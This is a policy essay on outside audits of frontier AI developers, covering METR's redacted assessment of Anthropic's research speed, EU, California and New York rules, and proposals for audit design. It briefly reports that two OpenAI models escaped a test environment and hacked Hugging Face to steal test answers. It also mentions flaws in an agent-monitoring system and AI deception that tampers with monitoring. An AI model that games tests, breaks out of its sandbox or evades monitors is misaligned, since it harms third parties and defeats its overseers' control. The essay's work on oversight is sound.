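METR had far more access to Anthropic than evaluators usually get, but Anthropic kept much of what METR saw out of the published report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free model access for the work.

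METR did not try out the unreleased models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR neither asked for nor received access to them, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. METR therefore depended on Anthropic's measurements being right, much as Britain's National Audit Office depends on the firms that audit councils.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it was unsure and said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. Other reasonable analyses of the scores on the main benchmark gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

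METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that the evaluators could and could not discuss. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of METR's most informative evidence. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can see which conclusions rest on missing evidence, but they can't judge whether that evidence supports them. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure is missing.

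Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Both reasons are plausible, and if other companies did speed up, the dangers that worry METR would grow. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made a given redaction for safety or to protect its business.

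At least one other METR report has lost less than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated at the top that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The speed of research is closer to a trade secret than this risk is, which may explain the difference. A short statement like METR's serves part of the purpose of a qualified audit opinion, because readers learn straight away whether important evidence is missing.

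METR did not finish one part of the November assessment, a check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion, and Bot Mutiny gives no reason. In a financial audit this would count as a restriction imposed by management, the more serious kind of scope limitation. The main estimate doesn't depend on the missing check, but the report doesn't show whether safety work was getting a steady share of the computing power.

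The length of the visit also affected what METR found. Its view of the bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of the report. A team that left after three weeks might have published a different conclusion with equal confidence.

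### What Anthropic told the public and what it told METR

METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered an overall speedup of more than two times plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

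The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how unsure the company was and how close the estimate was to two, a threshold in its safety policy. These omissions mattered because Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development more closely by the time it reaches that threshold. METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

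In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own threshold. Anthropic could fairly have summarised the review by the first judgement, and a critic by the second.

The redactions allowed the same kind of disagreement about the November assessment. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took the published report to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a financial filing that same week, Anthropic had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

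METR can also agree with a developer on different evidence from the developer's own. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low (METR, 2026). However, METR found that the report's evidence did not establish this. It agreed mainly because of its own later tests and because there was no sign that the model had automated a whole field. It also criticised a staff survey for its small sample and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The White House budget office seems to have made a similar mistake when it counted small agencies without scores as zeros.

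The February report also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. In its updated review, METR said it had not examined whether withholding this evidence was appropriate. METR had been better placed to assess what Anthropic withheld in its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), because Anthropic gave it both the redacted and unredacted drafts.

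### Reviews that a developer can block

Some evaluators can publish only if the developer agrees. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, which METR published in October. They called it "relatively lightweight" because they had worked only from the company's internal report. They also said that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that its comments had not changed their conclusions.

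This is a clear disclosure, but readers never see one if the developer blocks the review. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, four of them critical, and developers block two of the critical ones. Readers will see eight reviews, of which 25% are critical instead of 40%. Even if each published review is completely honest, together they can give readers too favourable a picture.

The three most detailed cases compare as follows.

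| What readers learn | METR on acceleration | Jurkovic and colleagues | AISI on Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Yes | Only that the review was light | Yes, for each run |
| Access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Work left out | Yes | Yes, everything outside the internal report | Yes |
| Cause | For the redactions | Yes, they agreed to the work before Anthropic offered better terms | Yes |
| Effect on the conclusion | Yes, but they can't check it | Only for Anthropic's comments | The direction but not the size |

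Anthropic announced the better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it will let evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees now have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

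Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio is at that level while it reviews the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. If SecureBio's review never appears, outsiders will not know whether SecureBio failed to finish it or Anthropic refused to approve it. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review.

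### Depending on the developer's goodwill

Chan attributed the short testing periods and limited connections to the voluntary nature of the access companies give. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and NDTV reports that both had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic later became more flexible in these talks.

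METR's November reports show that an evaluator in this position can still criticise its host. METR said that Anthropic's public account understated the acceleration, and it told readers how much evidence was missing. It also disclosed that a member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. But readers can't see any criticisms that evaluators softened or any tests they never asked for.

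Developers have some good reasons to be careful about what they share with evaluators. In August 2026, METR reported two security incidents from earlier that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and they later searched METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. This is a reason for developers to insist on good security at METR and to limit what it takes away from their offices, but not a reason to control its conclusions.

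In October 2026, METR published vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Employees of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks looking for them. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this, so readers have only the company's word for the repairs.

That same month, OpenAI fired the three safety researchers, citing its rules on sensitive information. Two of them say they were fired for communicating with outside evaluators. Companies need to be able to enforce confidentiality, and outsiders don't know enough about what the researchers shared to say who is right. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the firings could discourage staff from talking to evaluators, because employees may not know which conversations the rules allow.

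METR has good reason to worry about this because it relied on staff interviews for part of its work at Anthropic. In mid-October it proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff in private, publish assessments promptly and be open about limits on access. Private interviews would make it harder for managers to find out who said what, but they would not protect an employee who shared information that only a few people could have known.

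## What do AI laws require when an audit is missing or incomplete?

A company that has signed Europe's code of practice for AI can release a frontier model without any outside evaluation if it searches for a qualified evaluator and doesn't find one. It must explain this to the European Commission, but not to the public or a legislature. California does not require outside evaluation at all, and New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apparently won't either. Both states require large developers to publish how far outside evaluators were involved, but it seems a developer can lawfully report that none were.

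### Europe's Code and its two exceptions

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and further duties for the most advanced models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it can choose another way to do so.

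The Code's safety chapter, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to assess at least four risks before releasing a model: that it helps someone build weapons of mass destruction, escapes human control, enables large cyberattacks or manipulates people on a large scale. Both the company's own staff and independent evaluators must test the model for these risks. A developer may therefore have an outside evaluator for biology and none for manipulation.

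One exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks and must not raise any new kind of risk. The exception is reasonable for a smaller or cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. But it also applies when the earlier model was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, even if no outsider ever examined it. Few flagship models would probably qualify this way, since most would score higher than a model from mid-2025.

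The other exception is for a developer that can't find an evaluator. It must start looking early, for example by publishing a call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator, it may go ahead without one, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The Code does not specify how much to allow.

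The exception for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release, but developers could abuse it. A qualified evaluator needs expertise, good information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets, and must not depend on the developer financially. A developer could offer low pay, inconvenient dates or harsh confidentiality terms, which every qualified evaluator might refuse, and then report that its search had failed. The Code requires developers to give evaluators adequate access, computing power and time, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. However, these duties concern evaluators who are doing the work, and it is less clear that they apply to the terms of an offer nobody accepted.

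A call for evaluators lasting 20 working days, followed by an evaluation of the same length, would take eight weeks. OpenAI published the system cards for its last two flagship models less than 11 weeks apart, so a developer that starts searching late could easily run out of time. Outsiders could judge a developer's excuse that it found no evaluator by checking whether a rival found one for the same risk in the same month, but only if they knew about both searches.

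The Code partly makes up for a missing test before release, but only after the model is on the market and the public is using it. Signatories must then give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days, so these evaluators have a stronger right to publish than evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access.

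The Code does not require a full audit, even of signatories that never use an exception. It requires outsiders to evaluate models. Companies must also check at least once a year whether they have followed their own safety frameworks, but they can do this themselves. The Code calls for outside security reviews only if a company's internal expertise is inadequate.

### Who sees the explanation

A signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. If no outside evaluator took part, the signatory must explain in the report which exception applied and how it met the conditions. If outside evaluators took part, the signatory must explain why it chose them, describe the access and resources they had, and attach any available reports that confidentiality agreements allow it to share. It can redact the Model Report only where national security law requires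 this.

This is better disclosure to a regulator than most of the public-audit examples. The White House printed "N/A" for small US agencies without giving a reason, whereas the AI Office should learn both what is missing and why. It may learn this late, however, because a developer it believes is acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release. The interim report must give the reasons for releasing the model, but it doesn't have to explain why there was no external evaluator. The Office might therefore not learn why no outsider tested a model until three weeks after people began using it.

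The public gets much less information. Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary has to describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but it doesn't have to mention that an outside evaluation is missing. The Code also doesn't require the AI Office to pass the explanation on to the European Parliament.

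Members of the European Parliament can only ask questions about what they know to ask about. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

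### What the AI Office can check

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. Companies that ignore its requests for information or obstruct its evaluations risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

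The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. One set of questions covered independent external evaluations. The Commission has not named the companies that received those questions, so legislators can't tell which developers it asked or what they answered.

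The Office can legally demand far more access than a voluntary evaluator usually gets. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make a developer switch off software that would record what the evaluators do. These powers may be less useful for models that only employees use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that it is unclear how the Act applies to the Hugging Face attack, because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

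The Commission can hire independent experts to do the evaluations. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in the previous 12 months. This is a sensible safeguard, but it could shrink an already small pool of evaluators, because many of the most experienced ones work with developers under contract.

The Office also has few staff of its own. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates advanced models, while the Commission told a member of the Parliament that it had over 40, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100. The unit shares enforcement with another unit, and together they have 71 staff, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act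 Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

METR's recent assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people about 11 weeks, or 27.5 weeks of one person's work. If all 36 staff did nothing else for 44 weeks a year, they could complete roughly 57 assessments of that size. The experts who led the drafting expected the rules to apply to between five and 15 developers. With four risks each, that would mean 20 to 60 assessments a year.

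The unit would therefore have just enough time to examine every risk at every developer once a year, but none left to read Model Reports, investigate incidents or look at a developer's second flagship model. The drafters also warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the training-compute threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Unless the Commission raises that threshold, the amount there is to audit could grow much faster than the staff.

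### California and New York dropped their audits

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. According to ZwillGen, these summaries must include the results and whether third-party evaluators were involved, and developers can meet this requirement with a system card. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require an identical report, including "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

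The word "extent" leaves developers a lot of freedom. One company might name its evaluators and describe how long they worked and which safeguards were off. Another might write only that outside experts had contributed to its biology tests, and both would probably comply. When Anthropic kept the UK's AISI from testing Mythos 5.1, it could truthfully report that METR had taken part, and the wording would not have required it to mention AISI or explain why AISI was excluded.

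Both states considered going further. An earlier version of SB 53 required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would not have started until 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The version that Stanford Law School (2025) analysed that August still included the audit section. In September, the Assembly rewrote the bill around safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature.

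Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a similar duty in the December 2025 version of New York's law. Developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted summary and send it to a state agency. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version follows California's law more closely and seems to have dropped the yearly audit.

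These audits would have covered what Europe's Code leaves to the companies themselves, which is whether they follow their own safety rules.

In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of very expensive models to keep the ability to slow them or shut them down. This safeguard differs from an audit, although someone independent would presumably have to check that the switch works.

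### What state officials will report to legislatures

From January 2027, California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general to report on what whistleblowers have disclosed. Both reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. The law also requires large developers to send the emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state will therefore have some information about models the public has never seen, but only from the developers.

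A count of incidents doesn't show which developers went unexamined, and it can mislead. New York requires developers to report, among other incidents, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). A developer that monitors its models badly may never notice this. If a state reports two incidents one year and five the next, the models may have become more dangerous, or the developers may have become better at detecting incidents. If the state doesn't name the developers, a legislator can't compare the counts with how closely outsiders had examined each company.

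New York will have a better starting point for reporting on coverage. According to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, large developers must file disclosure statements with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay for its work, and the office will publish yearly reports on AI safety from 2028. The statements will give the office a list of the developers in its audit universe, which it could compare with their transparency reports to name those that had used no outside evaluators. Because the list would cover developers and not their individual models, it would not show how many internal models outside evaluators had missed.

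### Yearly audits of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly outside audits of the largest online services, and the EU has begun to apply this rule to AI. The European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT was now a "very large online search engine". Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that it is the first AI chatbot with this status. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has about 159 million. OpenAI has four months from the August notice to meet the stricter rules, so its first audit has not happened yet.

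Article 37 deals with incomplete audits much more directly than the AI laws do. Auditors who can't examine part of a service, or can't reach an opinion, must explain the circumstances and the reasons in their report. This resembles a financial auditor's duty when disclaiming an opinion. The service must publish the report, though it may remove confidential details. The Commission publishes the list of services that need an audit, so anyone can see when a report is missing.

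Audits of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act will cover only a small part of what worries AI safety researchers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that they will cover ChatGPT's search function. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher quoted by Uuk, points out that the Act doesn't regulate how companies build or train their models. The risks the Act covers include illegal content and harm to children and elections.

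A threshold based on European users also misses some of the most capable models, including restricted ones such as Mythos 5.1 and those that only employees use.

OpenAI will also hire and pay its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. Auditors in Gujarat faced little checking, but the Commission can fine a service up to 6% of its worldwide revenue for breaking the rules.

### New York City's missing bias audits

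New York City's experience suggests that a legal duty to audit AI tools achieves little if nobody knows who has to comply. Under the city's Local Law 144, employers that use software to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish the results and tell candidates about the software, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

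In December 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. His auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had found one. If all 17 were real violations, the city had detected about 6% of them. One company may account for several, and some may turn out to be lawful, but even if half were lawful, the city would have missed most of the rest.

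DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and the handling of complaints. The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to a statement from the Comptroller republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Job applicants often didn't know that software was screening them, so they had no reason to complain.

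Without a list of employers that use such software, outsiders can't tell from the lack of a published audit whether a company is breaking the law or reading applications by hand. The worst offenders are the hardest to find, because an employer that hides its software leaves no sign that an audit is missing. In the earlier deterrence example, cutting the detection rate from 50% to 6% would lower the expected penalty from $2,000 to $240.

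The city has a similar problem with its own software. A state audit in August 2026 found that the city relied on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest yearly report listed a record number of tools. That number could have risen because agencies use more AI or because they report it better.

Frontier AI developers are much easier to find than employers that use hiring software, because there are few of them and they advertise their flagship models. Their internal models are harder to find, like employers' hiring software, because outsiders may not know the models exist.

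### Would a legislator learn who was not examined?

| Law | Outside examination required? | Who learns that one is missing? | Would a legislator learn which developers were not examined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories, with two exceptions | The AI Office | No, unless the developer or the Office chooses to disclose it |
| California's SB 53 | No | Readers of each developer's own report | Not from the state's reports on incidents and whistleblowers |
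| New York's RAISE Act | Apparently not | Readers of each developer's own report, from 2027 | Only if the new office decides to include it from 2028 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, every year | The Commission and the public | Yes for very large services, but not for the models behind them |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yes, every year, for employers | Often nobody | No, because there is no list of employers that must comply |

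A California legislator could collect the developers' reports and list those that mention no outside evaluators. With only a handful of large developers, this might take an assistant a day or two. But the list would not show why an evaluator was missing, and vague wording in a report could make a brief consultation look like a thorough test.

### Should audits be compulsory while auditors are scarce?

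Opponents of an immediate mandate can point out that few people are able to do the work. Suppose a law required an outside evaluation for each of the Code's four risks whenever a developer released a flagship, and each evaluation took three people 20 working days. If every developer released about five flagships a year, which is OpenAI's recent pace, five developers would need the equivalent of 27 full-time evaluators and 15 developers would need 82.

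Those numbers are small for such a rich industry, but they don't include the time needed to design tests, which was five months for AISI's Zero Energy. Evaluators also can't easily switch subjects, since a biologist can't stand in for a hacking specialist.

A law that requires more audits than auditors can finish could create a backlog like the one in audits of English councils. It could also delay useful models, including ones that help defend computer systems, while developers wait to be audited. Lawmakers would then face pressure to accept quicker, less thorough evaluations.

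A weak mandatory audit might be worse than no audit if people trusted it too much. A law requiring audits now might lock in today's limited methods and let developers advertise a pass that meant very little.

The best argument for mandatory testing is that voluntary testing leaves out whichever developers prefer not to be tested. If the law guaranteed access, evaluators could also criticise a developer without worrying that it would withhold its next model from them.

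A mandate could also help end the shortage. Evaluation companies are more likely to train specialists if they know every large developer will need them by a certain date. California's abandoned plan to require audits from 2030 would have given them several years' notice. Without that requirement, they have to plan around promises that developers can change. But a law alone won't create demand. In New York City, employers that expect no enforcement have little reason to hire an auditor.

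The shortage of evaluators seems a good reason to phase audits in, perhaps starting with the most capable models, but a poor reason to drop them. California's 2030 date already allowed for the shortage. The shortage is an even weaker reason not to disclose missing evaluations in public reports. Signatories to Europe's Code must already explain in writing when they use no outside evaluator, and publishing that explanation would take none of the evaluators' time.

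## How could AI audits be designed so that gaps are smaller and visible?

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* reports that the accord also lacks detailed standards for what an auditor must test and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Researchers have proposed much more complete designs, and the record of public auditors suggests which parts would work.

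### Four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed ranking audits on four AI Assurance Levels. Each higher level gives auditors more access and gives readers more reason to trust the auditors' conclusion.

| Level | Time | Scope | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks | One AI system | Several versions of the model, with safeguards on and off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Undisclosed models, deliberate concealment, practices that differ from the documents |
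| 2, moderate | Months | One or more systems, plus company practices | Some technical data behind the model's answers, samples of logs, computing records, staff interviews | Faults in anything they did not sample, hidden training runs |
| 3, high | Several years, with constant monitoring | The whole company | The inner workings of every model, and any record or employee they ask for | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
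| 4, very high | Continuous | The whole company, including its hardware | Training data, tamper-evident records, unannounced visits | Very little, if the methods work |

Brundage and colleagues say auditors could already work at the first level, and count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the earliest examples. Fortune (2026) also describes this level as similar to existing outside evaluations. Brundage and colleagues expected the second level to be feasible by mid-2026, and possibly the third in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if investment began soon. They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second for the most advanced.

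METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic had much in common with the second level. But auditors at that level should also repeat some of the company's own tests, and METR did not test Anthropic's unreleased models.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover whole companies because an accurate audit of a flagship model can still mislead readers about its developer, which may be running a riskier version internally. The White House's average security score had a similar flaw because it left out the Defense Department.

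One label for a whole audit could still hide uneven work. If auditors spend months on biology and a week on information security, they should give each subject its own level.

### Where more auditors would come from

Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. They suggest teams that combine large accounting or security firms with small specialist groups, so that the scarce AI experts do only the work that needs them. They also propose training programmes and an accreditation scheme with several tiers and specialities. Governments could create steady demand for audits by buying AI for health and defence only from audited developers.

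They also want a non-profit overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s to inspect financial auditors. The non-profit could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, much as engineers rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat.

In England, stricter demands from regulators added to the work of council auditors, who were already scarce. This part of the plan carries a similar risk, because an overseer that raises standards faster than it accredits auditors could widen coverage gaps. Brundage and colleagues partly allow for this by proposing public reports on auditing capacity at least quarterly.

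California has begun a smaller scheme. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law on standards for organisations that employ AI evaluators and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An expert group was due in November to define an adequate audit and advise on whether to require evaluators inside companies. The registry could help European officials judge a developer's claim that it found no qualified evaluator, though it won't train any evaluators.

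Brundage has a stake in the growth of auditing because he co-founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes it. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he lists the institute's donors, who include the AI Underwriting Company and several current and former employees of frontier developers. No single donor provides a majority of the money.

### Government auditors or private ones?

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, a paper for the 2024 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, asked how to run the right audits of advanced AI, and run them well, with limited resources. They compared nine kinds of audit, including those of aircraft, nuclear plants' computer security, medical software, radio devices and company accounts. From these they derived three steps for choosing an auditor:

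1. Judge how critical the audit is, based on how severe and uncertain the risk is, how hard it is to check the company's claims, and how sensitive the information is.
2. Ask who has the skills, staff and access, or could build them efficiently, given the number of audits needed.
3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

Government staff do much of the auditing in nuclear security, where there are few companies and a failure could be catastrophic. Private parties do most of it for radio devices, which are numerous and less dangerous. For AI, Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in tests that involve critical risks and require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could examine company governance and most aspects of security, and run standard tests that require only the model's answers.

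They estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States might need hundreds of public staff, and that a single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors. These are rough figures, scaled to an American industry worth $25 billion in 2024. The comparison also covers only how countries divide the work and doesn't measure which division catches the most faults.

Brundage and colleagues prefer mostly private auditors with public oversight, because governments struggle to hire specialists and keep up with the industry. The two teams agree on much of the work and disagree mainly about the most sensitive tests. England has had trouble finding private firms to audit its councils, which is a reason to keep some public auditors. But government auditors' budgets may not keep pace with their duties, as Canada and Australia showed.

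### Who should pay?

Auditors who depend on a developer for their income have a reason to judge it leniently. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, raised this concern about evaluators' contracts.

Developers could instead pay a levy into a central fund that pays the auditors. Paying auditors from a central fund was one of the changes that made audits more honest in Gujarat. Suppose 15 developers need the 82 evaluators from the earlier example, and each evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including computing, for a total of $41 million. If the developers have a combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.041% would cover this, and a company with $50 million in revenue would pay about $20,000.

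A levy on revenue would raise almost nothing from a company that trains powerful models but sells little. Lawmakers could base the levy on spending on computing instead. They should also fix the rate in law, so that auditors don't have to ask for money from officials they may later criticise, as Canada's auditor had to.

Insurers could also fund audits. Brundage and colleagues argue that insurers have a strong financial reason to measure risk accurately. That seems right for ordinary losses, but an insurer that excludes or caps catastrophic losses has little reason to pay for tests of catastrophic risks. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a single funding model, but they say someone other than the developer must pay for audits at the third level.

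### Who should pick the auditor?

A regulator could assign auditors from an accredited list, at random where several are qualified. This would stop developers from choosing a lenient auditor, but it would not create more auditors. English councils already had centrally appointed auditors, and their audit backlog still grew.

The most serious objection is that each new auditor gives thieves another possible route to a model's weights. Developers can reduce the risk by making auditors work on company computers or in guarded rooms, and by dividing sensitive material among several auditors. Engineers have also tested sealed computing systems in which the auditor can't copy the model and the developer can't see the tests, but so far only on small models that no customer uses.

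Developers should be able to reject an auditor for poor security or a conflict of interest if they give the regulator a reason. The regulator could then see whether a company had rejected one auditor or every auditor on the list.

Frequent reassignment would also waste time. METR's view of Anthropic changed several times over eleven weeks, so a new team for every model might never get past its first impressions. Terms of two or three years would let auditors learn how a company works while limiting the cosy relationships that Olken feared in Indonesia.

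### Which developers should come first?

Brundage and colleagues would start with developers whose models are within a year of the best on a broad set of tests. General ability is a reasonable guide, but it can miss a model that is much stronger in one subject than in others, as Grok 4.7 is. Auditors should therefore rank developers separately for hacking, biology and other risks.

Compulsory audits would burden small developers most. Testing one model for four risks would take 240 person-days if three people spent 20 days on each risk, and would cost about $550,000 at the rate above. That is 5.5% of annual spending for a company that spends $10 million a year and 0.0055% for one that spends $10 billion. Brundage and colleagues accept that some startups might abandon a product because they could not afford even a basic audit.

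Funding audits from a levy would remove most of this burden, and regulators could exempt models well below the frontier. They should publish each exemption so that no company wrongly assumes it is exempt, a mistake at least one small US agency has made.

### Random or risk-based selection?

Auditors also have to choose among the models inside each company. Suppose a developer has 40 model versions and the auditors have time for 12. They pick the eight that look riskiest and draw four of the other 32 at random. If four of those 32 have a serious fault, and a full examination always finds it, the chance that the draw catches at least one is

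1 − (28 × 27 × 26 × 25) ÷ (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) ≈ 43%.

Drawing eight models instead of four would raise the chance to about 70%. Drawing four is still worthwhile, because a developer that doesn't know which models the auditors will pick can't prepare only those. But four clean results would be weak evidence that the other 28 were sound.

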